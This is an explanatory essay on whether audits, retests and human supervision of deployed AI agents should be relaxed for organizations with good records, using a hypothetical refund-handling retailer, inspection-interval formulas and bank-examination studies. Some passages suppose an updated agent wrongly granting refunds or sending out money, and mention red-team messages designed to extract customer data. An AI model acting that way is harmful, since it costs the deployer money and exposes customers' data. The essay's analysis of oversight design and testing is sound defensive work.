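# Should oversight of deployed AI agents relax as organizations appear more mature?

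## What oversight of deployed AI agents consists of, and why it might be relaxed

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model plans a task and carries it out over several steps, using tools such as databases, web browsers or payment systems, with limited direction from people. An agent is deployed when it is in real use. Businesses already use agents to write code, answer customers and run office workflows, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator. Oversight is whatever people do to check whether an agent behaves as it should, and to correct or stop it when it does not.

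Oversight takes time and money, and auditors and regulators in many industries spend less of both on organizations with good records. Whether they should do the same for organizations that build or run AI agents is an open question. In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held workshops with federal agencies and outside experts on how to monitor AI systems after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reported that participants did not agree on how often to check systems, or on whether to check on a schedule or in response to events. One participant asked how monitoring differed from an audit.

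### A retailer asks for fewer audits

Suppose a retailer puts an agent on its website to deal with customers. The agent looks up orders, changes delivery addresses and issues refunds up to a set amount. It runs on a model made by an AI company, which the retailer pays for access. The AI company is the developer, and the retailer is the deployer. An independent firm audits the retailer every three months. After four clean audits, the retailer asks to be audited once a year instead, arguing that its safety programme is now mature.

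An organization's maturity is how developed its safety programme is. People can't observe this directly, so they infer it from ratings, certificates, documents or past results, as the retailer does when it points to its four audits.

IMDA lists the parts of an agent as the model, the written instructions that define the agent's role, its memory, its tools, the protocols that connect it to other software, and the controls and logs around it. IMDA also distinguishes what an agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions, from how much it decides for itself, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. If the retailer raises the refund limit or drops a rule that a person must approve large refunds, the risk changes even though the model has not.

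Three layers of oversight surround this agent, and each can relax without the others.

The outermost layer of oversight is the audit of the organization. In an audit, people independent of the work carry out a structured check of whether a system or its safeguards meet stated requirements. At the retailer, auditors might ask who may change the agent's instructions, whether complaints about wrong refunds reach a manager, and whether staff follow the company's written procedures.

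Oversight also includes reassessing the agent, which means repeating the tests or risk analysis on which its approval rested. Testers might send it fraudulent refund claims, or messages designed to extract another customer's address, and compare the results with those from the original approval. Between reassessments, the retailer relies on monitoring, the ongoing collection and review of data on what the agent does in use. Monitoring can give early warning, but it does not replace testing, because a log of ordinary conversations may contain none of the attacks a tester would try.

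Day-to-day human supervision is the form of oversight closest to the work. IMDA describes four arrangements, from strictest to loosest: a person approves every action; a person and the agent work together, and the agent needs approval at significant steps; the agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures; or the agent acts alone while a person observes or reviews afterwards. A company can loosen supervision by formal decision, or without one if, for example, the employee who approves refunds stops reading them. IMDA therefore recommends regular audits of the human oversight, and suggests tracking how often people overrule the agent and how long they take to respond.

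The layers of oversight back one another up. A retest may expose a fault that the refund supervisor missed. If the supervisor has stopped checking and the retest now happens only once a year, the same fault can continue for months, so relaxing one layer may do harm when another has also been relaxed, even if it would be harmless alone.

"Less oversight" can also mean reducing the frequency, depth or scope of checks within a layer. The retailer's request concerns frequency, or how often audits and reassessments happen. A fault that appears at a random moment waits on average six weeks for a quarterly check and six months for a yearly one. An event trigger, which is a change or incident that requires a new check regardless of the schedule, can shorten that wait. Depth is how thoroughly auditors investigate, and one thorough audit a year could well find more than four shallow ones. *Frontier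 AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for companies that develop the most capable models. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest, they check enough for themselves to rule out serious deception. Scope is the set of systems and risks that auditors examine. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that when major risks fall outside the scope, customers may mistake a limited finding for a general endorsement. Desai runs an audit firm that sells AI assurance, and so has a commercial interest in stricter standards.

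### The case for relaxing

Qualified auditors are scarce, so each visit to a well-run retailer uses days that an auditor could have spent on one that is run less well. Brundage and colleagues describe a small pool of technical experts in frontier AI, many of whom own shares in the companies that need auditing. Demand is also growing. Six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

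Audits also draw staff away from safety and engineering work. Each extra audit brings interviews, document requests, walkthroughs and follow-up on repairs, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), which warns of "assurance fatigue" when audits come too often. The NIST workshops produced similar complaints about cost, paperwork and the difficulty of hiring people with the right skills.

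Relaxing oversight of some organizations could also let auditors focus where they do the most good. Internal auditors, who work inside an organization but report to its board, commonly set their priorities by risk instead of visiting every department in turn. By the same logic, an outside auditor with a fixed number of visits should make more of them to a firm that failed its last test. This works only if a good record indicates low risk. The size of the possible harm also matters. A careful retailer whose agent can move large sums may need more visits than a careless one whose agent can only tell customers the opening hours.

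Lighter oversight can also reward good work. Brundage and colleagues point out that if only some companies submit to audits, the responsible ones bear a burden that their rivals avoid. Auditing companies with good records less often would reduce that burden and give other firms a reason to improve before anyone forced them to.

The argument for relaxing human supervision is mostly about volume. No retailer could afford to have a person approve every step of thousands of conversations a day, and IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale.

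The scarcity of skilled auditors and the burden on staff are much stronger reasons to cut back on audits that require people to ask questions on site than to cut back on automated retests. Gomez and colleagues note that automated checks can gather evidence without repeated requests to staff, though an organization must first pay to build them and then monitor the checking software too. The retailer could therefore have a good argument for fewer auditor visits but a poor one for testing its agent less often.

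### The case against

The retailer's four clean audits cover the agent as it was at the time. Since then, the developer may have made a provider update, a change to the model or its serving software that alters every agent built on it. The retailer may have rewritten the instructions for a holiday sale or connected a new tool, and customers may have begun to ask for different things. Any resulting change over time in the agent's behaviour or accuracy is called drift, whether it comes from the system, its inputs or its surroundings. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit conclusion that was accurate when reached can mislead in some respects within days or weeks. Information decay here means a finding's loss of value over time as a guide to present conditions.

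One could reply that a mature organization is one that notices changes and retests without waiting for an auditor. If so, its record shows a lasting habit, which matters more than the state of the agent on any given day. This reply has some merit, but it relies on the organization's own checks instead of outside ones, and so depends on those internal checks remaining rigorous.

Complacency means checking less because one has come to expect that nothing is wrong. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), describes the closely related problem of automation bias, in which people trust an automated system too much because it has worked well so far. A supervisor who has seen a thousand correct refunds has little reason to read the next one closely. Managers and auditors can come to trust an organization in the same way. The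 long run of good results used to justify relaxing external checks can therefore also weaken internal ones.

An organization may also look more mature than it is. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and written incident-handling policies, but it left known vulnerabilities unpatched and attackers used them. Gomez and colleagues cite the case to show that technical controls can fail even when governance is sound on paper. Clean results may also reflect weak audits. Suppose each audit independently has a one-in-five chance of finding a particular serious fault. A retailer with that fault will still pass four audits in a row about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴).

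Rewards make this problem worse. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that once a measure becomes a target, people pursue the measure at the expense of what it was meant to track. If four clean audits earn a longer interval, the retailer has a motive to get them in the easiest way, including by narrowing the scope or choosing a lenient auditor. Companies in other industries have often chosen their own auditors, and Brundage and colleagues report that this has repeatedly caused trouble.

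### What an audit certifies

Organizations often support a claim of maturity with a certificate, so it matters what the certificate covers. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures through which an organization governs its AI. The *Service Terms* (2026) of UL Solutions, a large testing and certification company, state that its certificate under this standard covers the management system and does not certify any AI product or output. The certificate applies only to the scope assessed and only at the time of assessment.

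Suppose the retailer earns such a certificate in January for its good procedures. In March the developer updates the model, and the agent starts granting refunds it used to refuse. The January finding may still describe the procedures correctly, but it gives no direct information about the refunds, because those depend on the agent's model, instructions, tools and data, and the model has changed.

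UL Solutions handles this by requiring the customer to report, before deployment, any material change that could affect its conformity, including changes to models, data, uses and important outside providers. UL Solutions then decides whether to reassess. This safeguard works only when the customer knows about the change. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that they could see little of what outside providers' applications do, and found it hard to keep up with vendors' rapid releases. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's frontier model is fully credible only if that model or system has also been audited.

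Findings also go out of date at different rates. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about a model's behaviour to do so fastest, because both models and the methods of attacking them keep changing. They expect findings about logging, access controls and incident response to last longer, and findings about who makes decisions and who oversees them to last longest. Audits of governance are also the cheapest, but they cannot show by themselves that the technical safeguards work, so the longest-lasting findings are the least informative about the agent's current behaviour. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose periodic deep reviews of governance and safety culture, reviews triggered by releases and incidents, and continuous automated monitoring of fast-changing behaviour. Both proposals concern frontier developers and are based on reasoning about rates of change, not on a trial comparing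 schedules.

The certification scheme for AIUC-1, a standard for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents, already makes a comparable split. Fin's vendor page *AIUC-1 Certification* explains that the standard matters in customer service because agents there can read customer data, call tools and set off further workflows. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Ada* (2025), an entry for another seller of customer-service agents, describes certification as quarterly red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the system, and annual reviews of operational, legal and technical controls. Desai describes a newer offering that pairs AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an examination of a service company's general controls. Under arrangements like these, the retailer could have its controls reviewed once a year, but testers would still attack its agent every quarter.

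### What the evidence can show

Most research on whether good records justify fewer checks comes from outside AI. Mathematical inspection theory can show under which assumptions an inspector should visit a good performer less often, but not whether a given industry meets them. Statistical studies of banks, schools and workplaces can measure what happened after inspections became rarer. Programmes that exempted top-rated organizations are the closest match to the retailer's request, but their members differed from other organizations before they joined, so comparing them fairly is difficult. In all these settings, what is inspected usually changes more slowly than an agent whose model another company can replace.

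Accident investigations can trace, step by step, how safety practices weakened inside a well-regarded organization. But because they start from a failure, they cannot show how often similar organizations stayed safe. Tests of maturity ratings address that gap by comparing organizations' scores with their later performance. Experiments on human attention are more relevant to the supervisor who approves refunds than to boards or audit firms.

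Evidence from AI itself is newer. Measurements of drift can indicate how quickly a test result goes out of date, regardless of who runs the system. Incident reports show what has gone wrong at developers with established safety programmes, but developers can report only what they detect, so one that looks harder may appear worse. Current rules and standards specify review intervals, which reflect their drafters' judgement and sometimes what auditors could manage.

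## When inspection theory says a good record should mean fewer audits

A good record could justify fewer audits for two reasons. It may be evidence that an organization is less likely to fail, or the prospect of fewer audits may give organizations a reason to behave well. Engineering research on how often to check equipment that can fail unnoticed is relevant to the first reason, and economic research on how inspections change firms' choices is relevant to the second.

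### How long to wait between audits

Suppose auditors visit the retailer every T days and each audit costs c. Serious failures arise at random, at an average rate of λ per day, and each does harm worth h per day until the next audit finds it. More frequent audits cost more but catch failures sooner. The best interval minimizes the total cost of audits and harm.

Audits cost c/T per day. If λT is small, the chance of a failure between two audits is about λT, and the chance of more than one is negligible. A failure that arises at a random moment lasts T/2 days on average before the next audit, so it does harm of hT/2. The expected harm per interval is therefore λT × hT/2, which comes to λhT/2 per day. The total daily cost is:

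c/T + λhT/2

The cost of auditing falls as T grows and the cost of harm rises. Setting the derivative, −c/T² + λh/2, to zero gives the best interval:

T* = √(2c/(λh))

*Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) describes the best-known model of this type, by Barlow and colleagues, in which an inspection always detects a failure, takes no time and does not damage the system. The formula for T* requires the same assumptions, plus a constant failure rate and a small λT.

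Because of the square root, the best interval between audits grows slowly as an organization improves. If the failure rate falls to a quarter of what it was, the interval doubles. The retailer wants to go from quarterly to yearly audits, which would make the interval four times as long. If quarterly audits were right before, its failure rate would have to fall to a sixteenth of what it was to justify the change.

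Small errors in the interval raise the total cost only slightly. Doubling the best interval raises it by 25 per cent, but quadrupling the interval more than doubles the cost. Similarly, Kaio and Osaki found in a numerical example that three shortcut schedules all cost within half a per cent of the best one. An auditor can therefore use the formula as long as the estimate of the failure rate is roughly right.

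### Why provider updates limit the benefit of maturity

All the numbers in this example are invented. An audit costs $50,000, and an undetected failure does $20,000 of harm a day. The retailer has 1.4 organizational lapses a year on average, such as an employee raising the refund limit without approval. The developer updates the model 12 times a year, and each update has a 5 per cent chance of making the agent harmful, which adds an average of 0.6 failures a year. With a total of two failures a year, the best interval between audits is about 30 days.

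Now suppose the retailer's safety programme matures and lapses fall by three quarters, to 0.35 a year. Updates still add 0.6 failures a year, because the developer, not the retailer, makes them. The total falls only to 0.95, and the best interval rises to about 44 days. Even if lapses stopped, the best interval would be only 55 days.

The retailer could instead check every update separately, as soon as it arrives. If those checks catch every harmful update, the regular audits only need to find lapses. The best interval between audits is then about 36 days before the retailer matures and 72 days afterwards, so the fourfold improvement justifies fully doubling the interval.

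| Retailer | Separate check on each update? | Failures a year left for audits to find | Best interval | Yearly cost of audits and harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 2.0 | 30 days | $1.21 million |
| Mature | No | 0.95 | 44 days | $0.83 million |
| Ordinary | Yes | 1.4 | 36 days | $1.01 million, plus 12 checks |
| Mature | Yes | 0.35 | 72 days | $0.51 million, plus 12 checks |

The 12 extra checks are worth doing if each costs less than about $16,000 for the ordinary retailer or $27,000 for the mature one. The limit is higher for the mature retailer because updates make up a larger share of its remaining risk. An automated retest might well cost that little. If each check cost as much as a full audit, the 12 would add $600,000 a year, far more than they save. On these numbers, a mature retailer has more reason than an ordinary one to check updates, even though it has less reason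 to audit frequently.

A more general version of the formula supports the same conclusion. Kaio and Osaki let the failure rate change over time and find that the number of inspections per day should be proportional to the square root of the current failure rate. If failures tend to follow updates, checks should be more frequent after updates.

### What a clean record can prove

Auditors have to estimate the failure rate from what they know of the organization, and they can learn little from a short record. Suppose each audit independently has a probability p of finding a serious failure. The chance of 12 clean audits in a row is (1 − p)¹², which is 5 per cent when p is about 22 per cent, so after 12 clean audits the upper limit on p is about 22 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. After the retailer's four clean audits, the limit is about 53 per cent. To bring it below 5 per cent, the retailer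 would need 59 clean audits, which would take nearly 15 years at one per quarter.

The true rate may be much lower than these limits. Someone who initially thought every value of p equally likely would expect a rate of about 7 per cent after 12 clean audits. A record can also help tell good organizations from ordinary ones. In the invented example, the ordinary retailer has about a 25 per cent chance of getting through a year without a lapse, and the mature one about 70 per cent. If an auditor who catches every lapse starts out thinking the two types equally likely, one clean year should raise the estimated chance that the retailer is mature from 50 to 74 per cent. That is useful evidence, but an auditor who relaxed audits because of it would still have roughly a one-in-four chance of doing so for an ordinary retailer that had been lucky.

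*Was It Something I Ate?* (Alberini, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2005) gives a reason to expect a firm's record to predict its future compliance. In the paper's model, a firm that has broken rules before probably finds compliance expensive, so it is more likely to break them again and the regulator should inspect it more. The paper tests this model on 14,255 records from US seafood plants, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects. Plants did tend to stay compliant or non-compliant, especially on sanitation. However, the FDA did not appear to choose plants for inspection by past performance or product risk, although its policy was to concentrate on risky products.

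The seafood data also show the risk of judging maturity from documents. The FDA required each plant to write a plan for controlling food hazards and keep records showing that it followed the plan. The agency expected this to support good sanitation, but Alberini and colleagues found that compliance with the hazard-control rules did not improve compliance with the sanitation rules. A retailer's good paperwork on AI governance might be just as uninformative about its refunds.

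Provider updates further weaken an AI agent's record as evidence. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each update has a 5 per cent chance of making the agent harmful and nobody checks for this, the chance that a sound agent has had no harmful update is about 86 per cent after three monthly updates and 54 per cent after twelve.

If 12 audits each followed a different update and all were clean, they are still evidence about the developer's process for producing updates and how often those updates cause harm. But the same limit of 22 per cent applies, which is more than four times the rate in the example. And if the developer moves to a new kind of model, the process may have changed too.

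Sometimes nobody can estimate the failure rate. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* gives a minimax schedule for this case, which minimizes the worst possible expected cost. This schedule doesn't use an estimate of the failure rate, so a good record cannot lengthen the time between checks.

### Fewer audits as a reward

Even if a good record proves little about risk, the promise of fewer audits might still improve behaviour. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington proposed a model of how this could work, to explain why most US firms obeyed pollution rules that regulators seldom enforced with fines. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000) cites his figures for Connecticut, where regulators knew of about 800 violations in an average year but imposed penalties in only 21 cases, with an average penalty of $221.

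In Harrington's model, the regulator divides firms into a lenient group, which it inspects rarely, and a strict group, which it inspects often and fines more heavily. The regulator moves a firm from the lenient group to the strict group if an inspector catches it breaking the rules, and may move it back if a later inspection finds it complying. A firm in the strict group therefore has a reason to comply beyond avoiding the next fine, because complying can return it to the lenient group. Economists call this incentive leverage. It lets a regulator with small fines and few inspectors get more compliance than the fines alone would produce.

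In the model, firms always comply if compliance is very cheap and never comply if it is very expensive. Firms in between comply when they are in the strict group and violate when they are in the lenient one, so among these firms, those with the better official standing are the ones breaking the rules.

Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested this with 114 students playing for money. In one condition, compliance cost 200 experimental dollars a round. Players in the lenient group faced a 20 per cent chance of inspection and a fine of 50 if caught violating. Players in the strict group faced a 50 per cent chance and a fine of 300, but those who were inspected and had complied had a 90 per cent chance of returning to the lenient group. Players complied 11 per cent of the time in the lenient group and 63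 per cent in the strict group, even though compliance cost more than the strict group's expected fine of 150.

Light inspection did work when compliance was cheap. Players in the lenient group complied 83 per cent of the time when compliance cost 7 experimental dollars, less than their expected fine of 10. Students playing for about $13 are a weak guide to how companies behave, but the contrast suggests an auditor should ask whether compliance still costs a firm with a good record less than it could expect to lose from being caught under lighter inspection. For the retailer, that might be true of keeping logs, which costs little, but it is less likely to be true of paying staff to review refunds.

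The model also shows what happens if inspections of the lenient group stop. Call the chance of inspection p₁ in the lenient group and p₂ in the strict group, and let u be the chance that a compliant firm leaves the strict group after an inspection. Consider a firm with middling compliance costs. In each period it leaves the lenient group with probability p₁, because any inspection catches it violating, and leaves the strict group with probability p₂u. Over the long run, moves in the two directions must balance, so the share of time it spends in the lenient group, violating, is:

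p₂u / (p₁ + p₂u)

With the experiment's values, this share is 69 per cent. Halving p₁ to 10 per cent raises it to 82 per cent. If p₁ is zero, the share is 100 per cent, because a firm that reaches the lenient group can violate there indefinitely without an inspector sending it back. An outright exemption for top-rated organizations, such as England once gave its best-rated schools, has this weakness unless something other than a routine inspection can end the exemption.

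Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, shows how a regulator can keep the uninspected group. The regulator moves firms out of it at random, whatever their record, and lets them return only after they pass an inspection. This achieves a given level of partial compliance with fewer inspections than Harrington's scheme. But firms still violate whenever they are in the uninspected group, so the scheme suits a regulator who can tolerate violations part of the time.

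Friesen also shows that grouping firms by their record does not reduce the number of inspections needed for full compliance. A firm that always complies has no reason to fear the strict group, so the expected fine in the lenient group must exceed the firm's cost of compliance, which takes as many inspections as having no groups. This is a serious objection to rewarding good records with lighter audits wherever even occasional safety violations are unacceptable. The objection does not defeat the argument from evidence, because Friesen's result assumes the regulator already knows the firm's costs, whereas a real auditor may learn from the record which firms are careful.

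Harrington's incentive also can influence only the audited organization's own choices. The threat of monthly audits may persuade a retailer to keep reviewing refunds. It could also encourage the retailer to test the provider's next update for harm, but the retailer can't control whether that update is harmful.

### Responsive regulation

In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued more broadly for treating cooperative firms lightly. They proposed that regulators start with persuasion, escalate to warnings, fines and finally the loss of a licence only if a firm does not cooperate, and return to milder methods once it does. They expected most cases to end at the persuasion stage, partly because everyone knows the harsher stages exist.

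In *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, Scholz used evolutionary game theory to examine when such cooperation benefits society. The regulator's strategy has to be "at once vengeful and forgiving", and firms must care enough about future encounters to give up short-term gains from evasion. A start-up that expects to be sold or closed within a year may not give those encounters enough weight.

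Lighter treatment could also preserve firms' own motivation to comply. Heyes describes the economist Bruno Frey's idea of motivational crowding-out, in which people become less willing to do something voluntarily the harder others try to force them. Gray and Shadbegian (2005), in *When and Why do Plants Comply?*, note that researchers outside economics attribute high compliance to social norms and company culture, whereas Harrington attributed it to the threat of inspection. If those researchers are right, many firms would keep complying under lighter treatment, and constant suspicion might make some comply less.

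However, responsive regulation is a better argument for mild responses than for infrequent audits. A regulator can forgive a first mistake and help the firm correct it, but it can't respond at all unless it knows whether the firm is cooperating. For example, an auditor who finds a fault at the retailer could leave the result unpublished and allow a month to fix the problem, while continuing to audit as often as before.

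### Audits that miss faults or that firms can see coming

The formula for T* applies when every audit finds every failure. If an audit finds a failure only with probability d, some failures last through several audits, and the average time to detection grows from T/2 to T(2 − d)/(2d). The best interval then shrinks by a factor of √(d/(2 − d)), consistent with Kaio and Osaki's result for imperfect inspections. The 30-day interval in the example becomes about 17 days if each audit has a 50% chance of catching a failure, and about 10 days if the chance is 20%.

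Imperfect detection also raises the failure rate that is consistent with a clean record. If each audit would miss half of the failures present, 12 clean results are consistent with a true rate of up to about 44 per cent, instead of 22. This calculation assumes that each audit has an independent chance of finding what earlier ones missed. Auditors who repeat the same test may miss the same fault every time, in which case auditing more often will not help.

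Money may be better spent on improving audits than on adding more of them. In the same model, an audit that catches 80 per cent of failures is worth up to six times the price of one that catches 20 per cent, if each is run at its own best interval. Heyes reaches a similar conclusion by considering how firms hide violations. Some, for example, build clean but useless sections of a plant for inspectors to sample. In his model, hiding becomes more attractive when inspections are more frequent and less attractive when they are more thorough, which favours fewer but more thorough inspections. This is one of the better arguments for auditing the retailer less often, provided that the remaining audits become more thorough.

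Firms can also prepare for audits they can predict. In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) call this window dressing, where a firm makes an effort just before an inspection and relaxes just after. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi report in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* that US nursing homes do this even though their inspections are officially unannounced, because the timing follows a pattern. A retailer could do it very easily by tightening its agent's instructions the week before an audit and loosening them the week after.

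Varas and colleagues work out the best schedule for an inspector who wants both to learn a firm's quality and to keep it working hard. After each inspection, the firm gets a "holiday" of fixed length with no inspections. When the holiday ends, the inspector visits some firms at once and puts the rest into a pool, from which it picks at random. Inspections should follow a fixed schedule if learning matters most and be entirely random if effort matters most. The length of the holiday may depend on the result of the last inspection, so a good result can lead to a longer one. But because each inspection in the model fully reveals the firm's current quality, earlier passes add no information beyond the latest result.

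Predictable, periodic inspections can be better than randomly timed ones when firms can also report their own failures (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021, *Relational enforcement*). For AI agents, a mixture of the two looks practical, because unannounced automated tests would be inexpensive and hard to prepare for, while interviews with staff have to be scheduled.

Auditors can also use an AI agent's logs to check what it did months ago, whereas pollution inspectors can seldom measure last year's emissions. Cason and Gangadharan describe a tax experiment by Alm and colleagues in which catching one false return led to audits of either earlier or later years. People cheated more when only later years were at risk, since they could cheat until caught and then behave for a while. If the retailer keeps complete logs that it can't alter, an auditor who comes once a year can sample the whole year, so tidying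 up in the final week achieves little. Logs therefore reduce gaming, but prompt checks are still needed because harm can continue until an audit finds it.

### Rare catastrophes

Harm that builds up steadily, like a stream of wrong refunds, fits the formula well, but some faults do no harm until they cause an enormous loss. *Cost effective scheduling of imperfect inspections in systems with hidden failures* (Levitin, Xing and Huang, 2019) models systems of this type, in which a hidden failure leaves the system running but a fatal failure may follow and destroy it. An inspection is useful if it finds the hidden failure before the fatal one occurs.

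Suppose a fault in the agent would let an attacker steal $20 million, and that attackers discover such a fault on average once in every 1,000 days it exists. The expected harm is $20,000 a day, the same as before, so with two such faults a year the formula again gives a 30-day interval. But the record would look completely different, because with audits every 30 days the agent would be exposed for about 30 days a year, and the chance of a theft in any year would be about 3 per cent. The retailer would have roughly a three-in-four chance of going ten years without one. Anyone judging its safety could therefore learn very little from its lack of losses, and more from the faults that auditors found and fixed.

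The retailer may also prefer a longer interval than is good for everyone else. Heyes points out that a firm's wealth limits how much it can pay for the harm it does. If the retailer could pay only $5 million of the $20 million, it would bear a quarter of the expected loss, and the interval that minimized its own costs would double to about 60 days. The formula also counts only average losses, so people who would accept a higher average cost to avoid a ruinous loss should audit more often than the formula implies.

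Regular audits do not help when a fault causes a catastrophe immediately. If a bad update could lead an agent to send out all the money in an account within minutes, auditing monthly instead of yearly would barely reduce the risk. However good its record, the retailer would need to test the update before the agent used it or limit how much the agent could send.

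## What happens when inspections become less frequent: statistical studies

The formula for the best audit interval requires a failure rate, which someone has to measure in any real case. Economists have studied what happened at banks, factories, petrol stations and restaurants when inspectors came more or less often. Banks are the closest match to the retailer, because US law already allows more time between inspections of well-rated banks.

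### The 18-month rule for US banks

US regulators must normally examine every bank on site at least once every 12 months, but they may wait up to 18 months if the bank is small and in good condition. In September 2026 they doubled the size limit for the longer interval, from $3 billion in assets to $6 billion, according to OCC's *Agencies Reduce Regulatory Burden for Community Banks* (2026), a joint release from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and two other federal agencies. An earlier notice from OCC lists the other conditions. The bank must:

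- have an overall rating of 1 or 2, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst);
- be well capitalized, meaning that its capital is comfortably above the legal minimum;
- not be subject to a formal enforcement proceeding or order from a federal banking agency;
- not have had a change of control in the past 12 months.

Examiners base the overall rating, known as CAMELS, on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Gayed (2026) explains in *The Bank Exam Cycle Just Doubled. The Risk Test Did Not* that a bank also needs a 1 or 2 on the management component.

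The condition on changes of control is especially relevant to AI agents. A bank that was well run under its old owners may not be under its new ones, so its old rating does not qualify it for the longer interval. A similar rule for the retailer would suspend its eligibility for yearly audits whenever the developer replaced the model. If every monthly update counted as a replacement, the retailer would never be eligible, so the rule would have to define which changes were large enough to count.

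Between visits, regulators still monitor banks on the longer interval, mostly through their quarterly financial reports, and can send examiners early if something looks wrong.

The rule has steadily loosened. *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Rezende and Wu, 2013) traces it to 1992, when only banks with the top rating and less than $100 million in assets could qualify. By 2007, the limit had reached $500 million, and banks rated 2 could also qualify. The limit rose to $1 billion in 2016, which opened the longer interval to an estimated 611 institutions, according to *Agencies Finalize Extended Exam Cycle for Small Banks* (ABA Banking Journal, 2016). It rose to $3 billion in 2018. The latest increase could add up to 188 more institutions, according to *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle* (Sanneh, 2026). Gayed cites the agencies' estimate that 4,016 institutions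 may now qualify.

The rating condition excludes few banks. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) covers more than 200,000 US bank examinations between 2000 and 2023, and 89 per cent of the ratings in its quarterly data were a 1 or a 2. A standard that most organizations meet may screen out the worst, but it does little to identify the unusually mature.

Regulators are also narrowing what examiners look for. A rule the OCC announced in August (OCC, 2026) gives less weight to problems with policies, processes and documentation, and sets standards for when examiners may formally require a bank to fix something. Because the frequency and scope of examinations are changing at almost the same time, researchers will find it hard to separate their effects.

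### Whether banks did worse when examiners came less often

Comparing banks that have many examinations with banks that have few would be misleading. Regulators examine troubled banks more often, so examinations would appear to cause banks to fail. Correia and colleagues found that banks within a year of failing were examined every 177 days on average, compared with every 470 days for a mostly healthy group of banks whose examinations alternate between federal and state agencies.

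Rezende and Wu, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, got around this problem by using the size limit. They took banks that met every other condition for the longer interval, fitted a smooth curve relating size to performance, and looked for a sudden jump at the limit. A bank with $249 million in assets should be much like one with $251 million, except that examiners visit it less often. If bad loans jump at the limit, the difference in examinations is the likely cause. Statisticians call this method a regression discontinuity design. The effect of the interval is one jump divided by another:

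effect per day = jump in bad loans at the limit ÷ jump in days between examinations at the limit

Banks just under the limit went 98 days longer between examinations, on average, than banks just over it. The difference was less than six months because examiners did not keep exactly to the rule's 12-month and 18-month schedules.

Between 1994 and 2012, shortening the interval between inspections by 100 days cut the share of non-performing loans (those on which borrowers had fallen behind) by 0.64 percentage points, against an average of about 1 per cent. The share of loans that banks wrote off fell by 0.09 points, against an average of about 0.4 per cent. Banks' return on equity rose by 1.68 points, against an average of about 12 per cent.

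The finding is more convincing because the limit rose from $250 million to $500 million partway through the period. If some other rule also applied at $250 million, its effect would have remained there after the limit rose, so Rezende and Wu could subtract it. They also found no sign that banks stayed just under the limit to avoid examinations.

Every bank in this comparison had a good rating and enough capital, so the result is directly relevant to the retailer's request. Among banks with records good enough for a longer interval between inspections, those that got one did worse.

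Examinations usually lead banks to report worse figures. Correia and colleagues found that banks became much more likely to revise their published accounts in the month of an examination and just afterwards, and that failing banks mostly revised their income and capital downwards. More examinations should therefore reveal more bad loans, yet Rezende and Wu found fewer, which suggests that the decrease was not just a change in reporting. They think the examinations led banks to make safer loans, partly because examiners explain a bank's weaknesses to its managers and can take action against it.

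The estimate is surprisingly large, more than half the average rate of bad loans, and deserves some caution. It falls to 0.42 points for national banks alone, and to 0.43 points when Rezende and Wu look three years ahead instead of one. They warn that the result may not apply to banks far from the two size limits, so it cannot show what will happen at banks with $3 billion to $6 billion in assets.

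More bad loans do not always lead to more failures, either. When regulators raised the limit in 2018, they said the longer interval "should not appreciably increase" the affected banks' "risk of financial deterioration or failure", according to ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Issue Final Rule Extending Exam Cycle for More Banks* (2018). This is compatible with Rezende and Wu's finding if well-capitalized banks can absorb the extra losses. Federal bank supervision employed more than 10,000 people and cost more than $2 billion a year when Rezende and Wu wrote, so some extra bad loans might be acceptable in exchange for fewer examinations.

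A much larger loss of oversight did cause failures. In the 1980s, regional offices supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which mainly made home loans. In 1983, one office moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas after a long political campaign. According to Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left* (2020), 37 of the 48 people in its supervision department chose not to move, leaving two field agents to supervise almost 500 institutions. The office took at least two years to recover.

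The move happened for political reasons, not because of the thrifts' condition, so Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) could treat it as a natural experiment, an event that changes one thing much as a researcher would in a trial. Their paper, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, compares the affected thrifts with thrifts in other regions and with commercial banks in the same region. The affected thrifts grew faster, made riskier loans and relied more on low-quality capital. Bank Director reports that their risky real-estate investments rose by about 7 percentage points as a share of assets. Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that about 24 additional thrifts failed as a result, which cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion. The failures were also more expensive because regulators took longer to close insolvent thrifts.

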